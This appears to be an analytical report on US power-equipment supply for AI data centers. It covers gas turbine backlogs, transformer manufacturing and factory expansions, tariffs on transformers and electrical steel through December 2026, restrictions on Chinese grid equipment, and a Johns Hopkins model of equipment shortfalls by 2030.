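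Customers have also paid higher down payments, on reservations as well as orders, and these were the main reason GE Vernova generated $5.1 billion of free cash flow in the second quarter. But customers committed during a boom, when they could expect a slot to become more valuable, so the record doesn't show what they would do if power demand fell short of expectations or financing became hard to get.

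Firm orders are better evidence of a real project than reservations are. Strazik said GE Vernova does not book a turbine order without a firm path to completion, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. Siemens Energy expects reservations to become firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average. The number of reservations that GE Vernova reports converting to orders over the next few quarters will therefore be a better guide to future plants than the headline total.

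According to Strazik, construction after delivery can take another 18 months before a heavy-duty turbine is ready to run, while an aeroderivative may take six months. Some customers are buying both and using aeroderivatives first and heavy-duty turbines later. He expects heavy-duty machines that ship in 2030 and 2031 to enter service in 2032 and 2033.

This delay greatly reduces how much of the capacity on order can be running by the end of 2030. If every turbine took 18 months to install, only those shipped by mid-2029 would be running by then. GE Vernova plans to produce about 67 GW between mid-2026 and mid-2029, compared with 111 GW between mid-2026 and the end of 2030. Data centers account for about a fifth of its gigawatts under contract. If they receive the same share of deliveries, GE Vernova would have supplied them directly with about 13 GW of working turbines worldwide by the end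 of 2030. The figure could be higher because aeroderivative turbines start running sooner after delivery. Data centers will also draw grid power from turbines that utilities bought.

A finished plant still has to run reliably. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes data-center developers calling power companies and contractors for help with broken turbines because they have no maintenance expertise. These are anecdotes, and the newsletter gives no failure rate. It also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the AI company warns of fuel price shocks and pipeline constraints at projects that rely on on-site gas plants.

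## How quickly makers can add transformer and switchgear factories

Building a transformer takes weeks or a few months, but adding a factory takes about three years. *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (Vir, 2024) gives typical production times of 20 to 80 days at the US maker Prolec GE Waukesha. Even 80 days is less than a tenth of the 128-week average wait in 2025, because customers spend most of the wait waiting for production to start.

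### From design to delivery

Engineers first design the transformer to the customer's specification, setting the number of turns in the windings, the insulation distances and the cooling. Workers then build the core and the windings in parallel. For the core, machines cut electrical steel into strips, and workers stack them into vertical legs joined at the bottom by a crosspiece called a yoke. The strips overlap in small steps at the joints, because gaps there would waste energy and make the transformer louder.

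Winding is harder to automate. A winder rotates a large cylinder and guides paper-wrapped copper onto it, adding spacers that leave channels for oil. Each turn often has many parallel strands, and the winder swaps their positions at set points so they share the current evenly. A mistake can create a hot spot that destroys the transformer years later.

Workers lower the finished coils onto the core legs, add the top yoke and connect the leads. They then check the turns ratio, which must be within 0.5 percent of the design value, according to Prolec GE Waukesha's *Transformer Factory Testing* (2024).

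The assembly next goes into a drying oven. Up to 99 percent of a transformer's moisture is in its solid insulation, and conventional drying with hot air and a vacuum can take more than seven days for a 220 kV unit, according to Your Electrical Guide. In faster vapor-phase ovens, hot solvent vapor condenses on the insulation and heats it evenly, and pumps then draw out the solvent and water. Vir aims for a moisture content below 0.5 percent. Some transformers don't fit in the oven, and Virginia Transformer's *Transforming Energy for America* describes spraying these with hot oil under a vacuum instead.

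After drying, workers retighten the assembly and quickly seal it in its tank. They attach the bushings, fill the tank with oil under a vacuum to keep out air bubbles, and check for leaks for at least ten hours. The oil must soak in before the high-voltage tests, which include short pulses that imitate lightning. If a unit fails, workers may have to take it apart, rewind a coil and dry the assembly again.

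Workers usually drain the oil and remove the bushings from a large unit before transport, then refill the oil and reattach the bushings at the site. They also attach recorders that show whether a jolt could have damaged the windings. The heaviest units need special rail cars or trailers, and sometimes reinforced bridges. Michael Howard, who runs the Mississippi transformer maker Howard Industries, told Transformers Magazine (2026) that a plant for such units may have to move a million pounds, about 450 metric tons, across its floor.

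### What limits a factory's output

A factory can finish transformers only as fast as its slowest step allows. An oven that needs seven days per unit can dry about 52 a year. If a faster process takes three days, the same oven can dry about 120, but the factory can still finish only 60 if its winders make coils for only 60. Test bays can also limit output, and one failed unit can occupy a bay for weeks. Hitachi (2025) describes an expansion in Quebec that includes a new assembly line and two lines to supply it with cores and windings. The company says this will make production more continuous, which suggests that assembly crews sometimes had to wait for parts.

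Labor is a limit at every step. Siemens Energy originally planned to employ 559 people at its factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, and make 57 large transformers a year there. That is about ten workers for each transformer made per year, although some of the workers would repair old transformers. The Charlotte factory and Hitachi Energy's new plants in Virginia and Mississippi together require about 2,000 new workers. Both Hitachi plants are close to existing ones, so experienced staff can train the new hires.

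Late components can delay production at a factory that has enough workers and ovens. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the head of the component maker Trench Group, gives lead times of two years for bushings. This causes little delay while customers wait two and a half years for a transformer, because the transformer maker can order bushings as soon as it accepts a customer's order. If new factories cut the wait to less than two years, bushings could become the main limit.

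Bushing supply is growing. A manufacturer opened its first US bushing factory in Charlotte in August 2026, according to WSOC TV's *Manufacturer opens first US factory in Charlotte* (2026). Hitachi Energy is spending $106 million on a component plant in Alamo, Tennessee. The State of Tennessee's *Hitachi Energy to Expand Manufacturing Operations in Crockett County* (2025) lists high-voltage parts among the plant's products. Tap changers, which adjust the number of winding turns to keep the voltage steady as the load varies, also come from only a few specialists.

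Hitachi Energy plans to build a C$479 million transformer insulation factory in London, Ontario, according to The Canadian Press' *Hitachi announces $479M plan to build transformer insulation factory in London, Ont* (2026). The factory will make pressboard, a dense board of compressed wood fiber that separates the windings. It should be complete by 2028, according to Evertiq's *Hitachi Energy invests over $330M in transformer insulation factory in Ontario* (2026). This component plant is expected to cost more than twice the original budget for Siemens Energy's Charlotte transformer factory.

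Tanks, radiators and fittings are easier to get than core steel and windings. MES's *The Transformer Shortage Isn’t Really a Transformer Shortage* argues that core steel and windings are scarce, while the other parts come from separate suppliers with their own limits. MES helps transformer makers source those other parts, so it has an interest in the distinction, but far more companies can make a steel tank than can make electrical steel.

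### New plants for the largest transformers

Siemens Energy's factory in Charlotte, the first major new US plant for large transformers, is due to open in early 2027. The company announced it in February 2024 with a budget of $149.8 million, and planned to make 24 large transformers a year at first and 57 at full capacity, according to Manufacturing Dive. The example campus described earlier needs eight large transformers, five for its substation and three for its power plant. At full capacity, the factory could therefore equip about seven such campuses a year if utilities bought none of its transformers.

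Siemens Energy has since enlarged the project. In February 2026, the City of Charlotte's *Siemens Energy Expands Operations in Charlotte, Creating More Jobs* (2026) described further investment in the factory as part of a $421 million program across North Carolina. The company also plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030, according to Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026). That target appears to cover all its factories, so US buyers will get only part of the increase.

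Hitachi Energy is building a factory in South Boston, Virginia, that will be the largest power transformer plant in the US and is the main project in a $1 billion US program announced by Hitachi (2025). The plant costs $457 million and will nearly double a workforce of about 850, according to Electrek's *The US’s largest transformer factory is coming for the AI power boom*. It is due to start operating in the second half of 2028, according to Behr (2025) in *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory*. Hitachi has not disclosed how much output the plant will add and expects to need some time to reach full production, a company spokesman told Manufacturing Dive.

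Expanding an existing plant is cheaper than building a new one. Power Magazine reports that Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million to raise output at its Georgia plant by 70 percent, and that Hitachi's C$270 million project in Varennes, Quebec, will nearly triple the plant's output of large units. South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric aimed to raise US production by 30 percent by 2026 at its Alabama plant. Howard Industries is also moving toward larger units, with a $100 million expansion in Ellisville, Mississippi.

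A newer entrant, GameChange Energy (2026), broke ground in August on a factory expansion to make transformers of up to 300 MVA and 500 kV, which would suit the example campus. Production is due to begin in early 2028, and the company is already taking orders. Because utilities can take years to approve a new supplier, data-center developers may be among GameChange's first customers.

### Plants for smaller transformers

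Hitachi Energy's biggest US investment is for smaller power transformers. In September 2026 it announced a $528 million expansion in Gallman, Mississippi, to make transformers of 10 to 160 MVA and up to 230 kV (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). Construction will start in late 2026 and production in 2029, according to a Taiwanese news report (吳, 2026, *日立能源豪擲逾 5 億美元 美國最大投資落腳密西西比州*). The project will add 654 jobs to the 475 Hitachi already has in the county.

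Gallman can't supply the 345 kV transformers that the example campus uses. A gigawatt campus connected at 230 kV could use Gallman's largest units, but would need eight, including a spare, compared with five of 300 MVA. The plant will be more useful for data centers of 100 to 150 MW and for ordinary utility substations. It could also help buyers of larger transformers if Hitachi moved medium-sized orders there from plants equipped to build larger units.

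The shortage of distribution transformers should ease sooner. Eaton plans to open a $340 million plant for three-phase transformers in South Carolina in 2027, and Prolec GE is adding pad-mount capacity in Louisiana and Mexico, according to Power Magazine. GE Vernova is spending $34.5 million to expand transformer manufacturing in Louisiana (Lutz, 2026). In 2025, Wood Mackenzie still expected the shortage of three-phase pad-mounts to get worse, because data centers, factories and vehicle chargers all need them.

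| Plant | Product | Cost | Planned start | Added output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte | Large power transformers | $150 million at first | Early 2027 | 24 a year, later 57 | Manufacturing Dive; Power Magazine |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston | Large power transformers | $457 million | Second half of 2028 | Undisclosed | Electrek; Behr |
| Hitachi Energy, Varennes | Large power transformers | C$270 million | No date given | Nearly triples output | Power Magazine |
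| GameChange Energy | Up to 300 MVA and 500 kV | No figure given | Early 2028 | No figure given | GameChange Energy |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman | 10–160 MVA, up to 230 kV | $528 million | 2029 | Doubles Hitachi's US output in this class | Walton; 吳 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | $340 million | 2027 | No figure given | Power Magazine |

Industrial Info Resources' *Investments in U.S. Transformer Manufacturing Aim to Meet Surging Demand* counted about $2 billion of US transformer-factory projects in August 2026, and Gallman raised that total by a quarter a month later. These sums are a poor guide to how much supply will grow. Virginia Transformer expects to raise one plant's output by 70 percent for $40 million, while much of Gallman's larger budget pays for land and new buildings.

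### Switchgear and circuit breakers

Makers are also expanding production of high-voltage breakers, which have the longest waits of any switchgear. Siemens Energy is building a $300 million high-voltage switchgear factory in Pearl, Mississippi, with almost 300 jobs, according to Magnolia Tribune. Siemens Energy says the site will include a training center. Hitachi Energy committed $60 million to its breaker factory in Mount Pleasant, Pennsylvania (Hitachi, 2024). GE Vernova is also adding breaker and switchgear capacity in Pennsylvania, according to American Machinist's *GE Expanding Power Transmission Plant* (2026).

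Production of medium-voltage equipment is easier to expand because much of the work is assembling and wiring cabinets, which needs no drying ovens or very heavy cranes. Siemens, a separate company from Siemens Energy, has opened a site near Raleigh, North Carolina, where it mounts medium-voltage equipment on frames ready for installation (Evertiq's *Siemens officially opens new Raleigh area facility* (2026)).

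### Promised and actual opening dates

Most of these projects are too recent to judge, but the two largest plants for big transformers have both missed an early target. Siemens Energy promised the first Charlotte transformers in early 2026, but by June 2025 it expected to start production in 2027 (Steitz 2025, *Siemens Energy Targets US Transformer Production in 2027, Can Further Expand Factory*). At the planned initial rate, that year's delay means 24 fewer large transformers, which would have supplied three of the example campuses.

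Hitachi planned to start building in South Boston before the end of 2025. *Hitachi Energy begins construction of US power transformer facility* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported the start of construction on June 30, 2026. Crews may have prepared the site before then, and Hitachi could still meet its 2028 date. But construction started six months late, and an opening in the second half of 2028 would leave little time for further delays, so a first delivery in 2029 wouldn't be surprising.

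The Charlotte bushing factory and the Siemens site near Raleigh opened in 2026. Neither has to wind, dry and test complete transformers, so their openings are weak evidence about whether Hitachi will finish on time.

### Why makers hesitate, and what has changed their minds

Transformer makers have historically earned low margins, and their factories are expensive. In Transformer Technology's *Siemens Energy to Begin U.S. Production of Large Power Transformers by 2027*, Siemens Energy board member Tim Holt said grid booms usually last two to three years. The Charlotte factory will have taken about three years from announcement to production, and the South Boston factory is on a similar schedule. A maker that waited for proof of a boom before building could therefore open its factory just as a boom of normal length ended.

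How quickly a new factory recovers its cost depends on how long the boom lasts, as Charlotte's original figures show. If the factory sells 57 transformers a year for $6 million each, with margins of a fifth of the price, as Wood Mackenzie's Schwartz estimated, it earns about $68 million a year and recovers its $150 million cost in a little over two years. Schwartz's figures imply that before 2020 prices were about 42 percent lower and margins were about 9 percent of the price. At those levels, the factory would earn only $17 million a year and need almost nine years to recover its cost, or longer if some of its production slots were empty.

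Makers are investing now mainly because they expect this boom to last. Holt predicted a longer boom than usual, and Siemens Energy says it could expand its Charlotte factory again if demand and import tariffs stay high. Governments have shared some of the cost. North Carolina gave Siemens Energy a job-creation grant, and Mississippi is supporting the Gallman project with tax incentives and site work.

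Framework contracts, such as Hitachi's eight-year agreement with Sweden's grid operator, reduce the risk of empty production slots. They usually set a minimum quantity and a formula that adjusts the price for steel and copper costs. If customers committed to buying 30 of the Charlotte factory's 57 annual units for eight years, those sales would recover the factory's original cost in a little over four years at today's margins. The maker could then survive a weak market for the rest of its output.

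Prepayments let a maker pay for a factory before it has anything to sell. A 20 percent deposit on two years of Charlotte's full output would raise about $137 million, almost the factory's whole original budget. The maker has to deliver transformers in return, but it pays no interest on the money. GE Vernova is funding its turbine expansion this way, but it is less clear how much transformer makers rely on prepayments.

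Standard designs can raise output without a new building, because winders could make the same coil many times instead of a different one for almost every order. If repetition cut winding time by 10 percent, a factory limited by its winders could finish about 11 percent more units. Standard designs would also let the factory stock bushings before it knew which site would receive each transformer.

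Hitachi's factories share a design and manufacturing system called TrafoStar. In *Navigating a Transformer Crunch With Innovation*, Romeo (2026) says the system makes production faster to copy and scale, but doesn't say how much time it saves. The transformers still vary because utilities specify different voltages, fault limits and dimensions. The largest gains would come if several utilities agreed to buy the same few models. They would have to accept some units that were larger or more expensive than a site needed, and their engineers would have to give up specifications they trust.

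### When waits could shorten

If Siemens Energy's 50 percent increase in transformer capacity runs from 2026 to 2030, it averages about 11 percent a year. US demand for power transformers grew about 14 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, by Wood Mackenzie's figures. An expansion at Siemens Energy's pace would fall behind demand if demand kept growing at that rate.

A simple model gives a rough range for large transformers. It starts at the end of 2026 with deliveries of 100 units a year to US buyers, new orders of 110 a year and a queue of 270. If factories open on schedule, deliveries rise to 105 in 2027, 115 in 2028, 130 in 2029 and 140 from 2030. These figures include imports, which supply more than 80 percent of the large power transformers in the United States, according to Holt. Doubling US production would therefore raise total supply by less than 20 percent. The 40 percent increase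 in the model also requires more imports.

In the on-schedule case, customers place 220 new orders and receive 220 transformers by the end of 2028, so the queue is still 270. Factories then deliver 130 in 2029 and 140 in 2030, so a customer who orders at the end of 2028 waits 24 months. The same method gives the other waits in the table.

| Wait for a new order, in months | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
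|---|---|---|---|
| Factories on schedule, orders flat | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| Factories on schedule, orders grow 14% a year | 29 | 25 | 28 |
| Factories a year late, orders flat | 31 | 27 | 22 |
| Factories a year late, orders grow 14% a year | 31 | 29 | 31 |
| No new factories, orders flat | 32 | 35 | 37 |

Waits for large transformers will most likely stay at around two years or more through 2028. They could fall to about a year and a half by the end of 2030, but only if orders stop growing and the new plants open on time. If many orders were canceled, waits would fall sooner. A shortage of electrical steel or bushings would delay the drop by keeping the new factories from running at full speed.

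Waits for distribution transformers could begin to ease in 2027 or 2028 if data centers don't absorb the new output. Gallman won't add to the supply of medium-sized power transformers before 2029. A data center due to open at the end of 2030 needs its main transformers by about the middle of that year, so at most 18 months of Gallman's production would arrive in time.

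## Trade data and tariffs on transformers and electrical steel

Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply 80 percent of US power transformers and 50 percent of distribution transformers in 2025, according to Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* At those shares, US factories make 20 of every 100 power transformers the country buys. If imports fell by 10 percent, the country would lose eight of those 100, and US factories would have to raise output by 40 percent to replace them.

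Other estimates agree, including the one from Tim Holt of Siemens Energy, but few are independent. Chopra and Boucher, also of Wood Mackenzie, wrote in 2024 that domestic supply could meet only about 20 percent of US transformer demand. These figures give no sign that dependence on imports fell between 2024 and 2025.

### Where the imports come from

Mexico is by far the largest foreign supplier of transformers to the United States. It accounted for 34 percent of US transformer imports by value in the year to July 2026, according to *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), an analysis of trade data by the Climate Leadership Council, a policy group. About 95 percent of Mexico's transformer exports go to the United States, and they travel overland, which matters for such heavy equipment. Most of the other imports come from long-standing suppliers in North America, Asia and Europe. South Korea is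 still among them, although US makers won antidumping duties on large Korean transformers in 2012.

Mexico's 34 percent share covers transformers of every size, so its share of the 345 kV units that a gigawatt campus needs could be quite different. The international customs code for the largest liquid-filled transformers starts at 10 MVA, so it includes both small substation units and 500 MVA ones.

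China also affects the US market by selling materials and parts to transformer factories in other countries. The Climate Leadership Council compares this with rare-earth magnets. In October 2025, China announced controls, since paused, on some foreign-made products containing rare earths processed in China. Similar controls on transformer materials could delay transformers built in Mexico or South Korea.

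### Electrical steel

Only one US company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes grain-oriented electrical steel. It acquired the business when it bought AK Steel in 2020. The main foreign producers include Baowu in China, Nippon Steel and JFE in Japan, POSCO in South Korea and Thyssenkrupp in Germany.

The electrical steel used in transformers contains about 3 percent silicon, which reduces stray currents but makes the steel brittle and hard to roll. After rolling it to about a quarter of a millimeter, the mill heats the coils to around 1,200 °C in a cycle that lasts several days. Crystals that point in the rolling direction grow and absorb their neighbors. Small errors in chemistry or temperature spoil this step, so an ordinary steel mill can't easily switch to making electrical steel.

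Grades differ mainly in how much energy the core wastes as its magnetism reverses. A conventional grade loses about 1.2 watts per kilogram under a standard 50-hertz test, and the best grades lose about 0.85. At those rates, a 100-ton core continuously loses 120 kilowatts with the conventional grade and 85 with the best, whether or not the transformer carries any load. The better steel saves about 307 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $15,000 at $50 per megawatt-hour, or about $460,000 over 30 years. Buyers of large transformers therefore often insist on the better grades, so a country can have enough electrical steel in total but too little of the kind its factories need.

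Efficiency standards for distribution transformers affect demand for the same steel. The Department of Energy first proposed a rule that favored amorphous metal, which is cooled too fast to form crystals and wastes less energy. The milder final rule of 2024 gives makers until 2029 to comply. Walton (2026) reports in *DOE mulls changes to Biden-era transformer rule, raising utility concerns* that the department is now considering changes and argues that the rule may threaten national security. Utility associations supported the 2024 standards and oppose repealing them. Makers have had two years to plan for the rule, and a reversal could waste some of that work.

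### How imported cores avoided the steel duty

President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on steel in 2018 under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty covered electrical steel but not finished transformer cores or laminations, the thin sheets cut to shape for a core. A US transformer factory that imported $400,000 of electrical steel owed $100,000 in duty. If a plant in Canada or Mexico cut and stacked the same steel first, the factory owed no steel duty on the core.

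The loophole took seven years to close. In May 2020 the US Department of Commerce (2021) opened an investigation into imported laminations, cores and transformers, after requests from members of Congress and a maker of grain-oriented steel. Trump excluded Mexico from any resulting measures in November and took no action before he left office, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Releases Electrical Transformers Section 232 National Security Report* (2021). Senators Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Bob Casey of Pennsylvania, the two states where Cleveland-Cliffs makes its electrical steel, later asked the department to act. They argued that unfair imports of products containing electrical steel endangered the steel's US supply chain and producer (Inside U.S. Trade's *Sens. Brown, Casey urge Raimondo to add electrical steel to 232 tariffs*).

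In August 2025 the Trump administration extended the steel duty, by then 50 percent, to laminations and cores. Cleveland-Cliffs' chief executive, Lourenco Goncalves, thanked the administration, according to Recycling Today's *Cleveland-Cliffs applauds tariffs expansion*. The duty applied to the value of the steel in each product, so the $400,000 of steel in our example incurred a $200,000 duty whether it arrived as a coil or as a core.

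Changes in 2026 reopened part of the tariff gap between electrical steel and the parts made from it. The tariff on electrical steel is still 50 percent, but laminations and cores are taxed at 25 percent of their full value. If cutting and stacking turns $400,000 of steel into a core worth $550,000, the tariff on the core is about $138,000, which is $62,000 less than on the raw steel. US transformer makers therefore again have a reason to have their core work done abroad.

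### Metal duties since 2025

Trump restored a 25 percent duty on steel and aluminum from all countries in March 2025 and doubled it in June. Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that the June order applied the steel duty only to an item's steel content. A 50 percent duty on copper products followed at the start of August. The Commerce Secretary's recommendations had included a 30 percent duty, according to the copper proclamation in the Federal Register. Later in August, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) extended the steel and aluminum duties to more than 400 additional product types, including transformer cores.

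Before Trump changed the system in April 2026, importers had to work out how much of each product's value was metal, and could lower their bill by understating it. His proclamation, *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (Federal Register, 2026), applies the duties to each product's full customs value. The rate is 50 percent for basic metals, 25 percent for many products made largely of metal, and 15 percent for some industrial and grid equipment until the end of 2027. The National Law Review explains that importers pay only once on a product made of several metals.

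### Country tariffs and their replacements

Trump also imposed tariffs on almost every country in April 2025 under an emergency-powers law. Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker* lists the rates that followed in August, including 15 percent for the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Mexican and Canadian goods that qualified under the North American trade agreement were exempt. The Supreme Court struck these tariffs down on February 20, 2026.

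Four days later, the administration imposed a 10 percent duty under Section 122, which allows temporary tariffs for 150 days. When that duty expired on July 24, new ones took effect under Section 301, which covers unfair foreign trade practices, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026). The new duties are a response to forced labor in supply chains and range from 10 to 12.5 percent for most trading partners. Goods already subject to the metal duties are exempt, including most imported transformers.

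More tariffs may follow. On November 25 the Office of the US Trade Representative found that 14 economies had unfairly built up excess manufacturing capacity. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports draft tariff ceilings of 15 percent for South Korea, Japan and the European Union and 20 percent for most Chinese goods. The office has made no finding on Mexico, and none of these tariffs was in effect in early December.

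### Rates in December 2026

In June, the administration revised the lists that set the current rates. The Federal Register's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026) puts flat-rolled alloy steel, the category that includes electrical steel, in the 50 percent tier. The White House's *Annex I-B* (2026) lists products at 25 percent, and its *Annex III* (2026) lists those at the temporary 15 percent rate, which includes the normal customs duty.

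| Import | Rate in December 2026 | Rate from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Grain-oriented electrical steel | 50% | 50% |
| Transformer laminations and cores | 25% | 25% |
| Liquid-filled transformers up to 10 MVA | 25% | 25% |
| Liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA | 15% | 25% |
| Dry-type transformers, 1 to 500 kVA | 25% | 25% |
| Dry-type transformers above 500 kVA | 15% | 25% |
| Most other transformer parts | 15% | 25% |
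| Gas turbines up to 5 MW | 25% | 25% |

Importers therefore pay a higher rate on a data center's 2.5 MVA pad-mount transformers than on its 300 MVA substation transformers. Most products in the 15 and 25 percent tiers qualify for a 10 percent rate if at least 85 percent of their metal, by weight, comes from the United States. The June changes lowered that threshold from 95 percent.

The tariff on parts in the 25 percent tier drops to 15 percent if a US factory imports them only to make "fixed industrial equipment" from the 15 percent list. Large transformers are on that list, but Annex I-B does not specify whether they count as fixed industrial equipment. If they do, the tariff on a core for a large transformer is 15 percent, and importing finished cores instead of raw steel saves even more.

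### The duty on one transformer

Suppose a developer imports a 300 MVA transformer worth $6 million, including $1 million of steel. In January 2026, a German unit owed 50 percent on the steel and 15 percent on everything else:

0.50 × $1 million + 0.15 × $5 million = $1.25 million

In December 2026 the duty on the unit is 15 percent of the full $6 million, or $900,000. A Mexican unit that qualified under the North American trade agreement was subject only to the $500,000 steel duty in January. The duty on it is now also $900,000, because the 15 percent rate applies to Mexico.

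| Date of import | From Germany | From Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $1.25 million | $0.5 million |
| December 2026 | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| December 2026, at least 85% US metal | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| January 2028 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The January 2026 figures assume that customs charged the steel duty on the transformer's steel content. The January 2026 and 2028 figures leave out the normal customs duty, which is small.

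The April changes thus cut the duty on a German transformer and raised it on one from Mexico, which supplies a third of US transformer imports. The duty on the Mexican unit would have fallen only if steel made up more than 30 percent of its value. Smaller Mexican transformers had the largest increase. For a pad-mount transformer with the same one-sixth share of steel, the duty rose from about 8 percent of its value to 25 percent, unless it contains enough US metal to qualify for the 10 percent rate.

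US factories still have a tariff advantage. A domestic maker that imports $400,000 of electrical steel for this transformer owes $200,000 in tariffs, compared with $900,000 for a competitor that imports the finished unit. But a US factory with no free production slots can't use that advantage to win more orders.

### Who pays

There is little direct evidence on who has paid the tariffs. Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2025 that they would raise the cost of both imported and US-made transformers. Power Magazine explains that US-made transformers are affected because domestic factories use foreign electrical steel, cores and copper wire. Neither source measures the effect. Transformer prices were already rising before 2025, so simply comparing prices before and after the tariffs would overstate their effect.

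Buyers probably pay most of the cost of the tariffs. A foreign maker has little reason to absorb a US duty when customers elsewhere are waiting for the same factory slots. Orders placed before the tariffs may be an exception, since who pays a new duty depends on the contract. Refunds of the country tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down go to the importer, so a buyer who paid a surcharge may have to negotiate for a share.

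AI developers can easily afford the duties. If the gigawatt campus described earlier imported its eight large transformers at $6 million each and its 560 pad-mounts at $150,000 each, it would owe about $28 million in duties. That is less than 0.1 percent of the cost of eight Abilene-sized buildings with their chips, and about as much as one building loses by standing idle for two weeks. A utility that buys the same transformers passes the cost on to its customers through electricity rates.

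### Effects on imports and investment

The trade data can't yet show whether tariffs have reduced imports of large transformers. At the average wait of 128 weeks, a unit ordered when the 2025 steel duty began would arrive in late August 2027. Imports during 2025 and 2026 mostly reflect orders from 2023 and 2024. Pad-mounted transformers have shorter waits, so any effect should appear in their imports first.

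The same delay limits the benefit of the temporary 15 percent rate. A transformer with a 128-week wait had to be ordered by mid-July 2025, nine months before Trump announced the rate, to arrive before the rate expires at the end of 2027. A developer who orders one today can expect to pay 25 percent. The lower rate helps customers who have already ordered but gives new buyers no reason to import more.

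The announced US factories are weak evidence that tariffs increase investment. Manufacturers had already committed $1.8 billion to North American expansions between 2023 and mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, and Siemens Energy announced its Charlotte plant a year before the new steel duties. High prices and long order queues gave these companies enough reason to build. Tariffs may matter more for later decisions, such as whether Siemens Energy expands the Charlotte plant again.

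### The case for and against tariffs

The strongest security argument is that if Cleveland-Cliffs lost its customers to foreign cores and closed its electrical steel mills, the United States would depend entirely on imports for the core of every conventional transformer. Restarting production would take years. Brown and Casey made essentially this argument to the Commerce Department. This risk justifies treating cores and raw steel alike, as the August 2025 rules did but the current rules do not.

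Supporters also argue that tariffs increase domestic production. Trump's April proclamation reports that US steel mills were running at about 77 percent of capacity, up from 72 percent in 2017, and that the Commerce Secretary credits the tariffs with the increase. Those figures cover all steel and do not separate out electrical steel. Higher use of existing mills also does not add transformer factories.

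The main objection to the tariffs is that they already apply, while most of the new plants for large transformers open between 2027 and 2029. Until then, US factories are full and utilities and developers have to keep importing, so a tariff mostly raises the price of transformers they would have bought anyway. It could also lengthen waits if foreign makers gave their next free production slots to customers in other countries. Because US buyers are already willing to pay high prices, a 15 percent duty probably diverts few transformers, but a 25 percent duty on pad-mounts, which are cheaper and easier to sell elsewhere, could divert more.

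Frequent tariff changes also weaken the incentive to build factories. Between March 2025 and June 2026 the administration changed the rate, coverage or method of the metal duties at least five times, and another increase is due in 2028. A company that expects the duty to change again before a new factory pays for itself won't count on the duty when deciding whether to build.

The government can support domestic factories without tariffs, which raise the price of imports. In April 2026 the White House declared grid equipment essential to national defense under the Defense Production Act, which lets the Department of Energy finance factories directly. PolicyRisk's *Feds Push Domestic Production of Power Grid Transformers* lists transformers, high-voltage breakers and electrical core steel among the items covered. Factories financed this way would add capacity, but they would take as long to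 build as those built in response to tariffs.

### Restrictions on Chinese equipment

Trump first restricted foreign grid equipment in 2020 and greatly expanded the policy on August 26, 2026. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lets the Department of Energy block purchases of foreign-made grid equipment when a supplier has ties to certain governments and the department finds a security risk. According to Martin's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (2026), the order covers suppliers connected to 24 countries, of which China is the main source of power equipment.

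The order blocks nothing until the department makes those findings, although press reports call it a ban. The implementing rules are due by December 24. The order covers substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, generation turbines, backup generators and UPS systems that support critical infrastructure. It excludes local distribution and lines below 69 kV (Morgan Lewis, *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer*, 2026). It could therefore cover a campus's main substation, but probably not its pad-mount transformers.

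The effect on supply depends on how the department treats components. The order also covers equipment with a "critical component", software or remote-access service from a restricted supplier. A narrow rule aimed at Chinese controls and remote access would affect few large transformers. If the department counted Chinese bushings, tap changers or core steel as critical components, the rule could also block transformers from Mexico or South Korea that contain them. Their makers would then have to find new suppliers for parts that are already scarce.

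Equipment makers have asked for clearer rules, especially for software whose country of origin is hard to determine (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). The industry supports the order's aim but wants restrictions based on what a device can do instead of where it was made (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expect that complying could slow projects and make them more expensive. The order allows the department to publish a list of approved vendors and equipment, which can reduce that risk.

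In 2025, Congress tightened limits on Chinese-linked content in energy projects that claim federal tax credits, Power Magazine reports. The limits mainly affect wind, solar and battery developers, who may now compete with data centers for transformers free of Chinese parts.

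## Models of how far equipment supply will fall short by 2030

Estimating a shortfall requires comparing manufacturers' planned output with a forecast of need. The most detailed public model to do this is by Boyu Yao and Yury Dvorkin at Johns Hopkins University. In their baseline, they project that the United States will be short 120.3 GVA of grid and data-center equipment in 2030, or 16.0 percent of what it needs. With high growth, the shortfall is 269.6 GVA, or 28.5 percent. The model covers transformers, UPS systems and the power electronics that connect solar farms, wind turbines, batteries and vehicle chargers, but not switchgear, backup generators or gas turbines. The study was released as a preprint in April 2026 and published in *Cell Reports Sustainability* in November.

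### How the Johns Hopkins model works

The model tracks equipment by the year of installation. The share of a year's equipment still working at age t is:

S(t) = exp[−(t/α)^β]

Here α sets the typical lifetime and β sets how closely failures cluster around it. For transformers, α is 49.6 years and β is 4.6, so half the units fail by about age 46. In the model, 2.9 GVA of every 100 GVA installed in 1990 retires in 2030 and is added to that year's demand. UPS systems have a median life of less than nine years, so data centers have to replace them much sooner.

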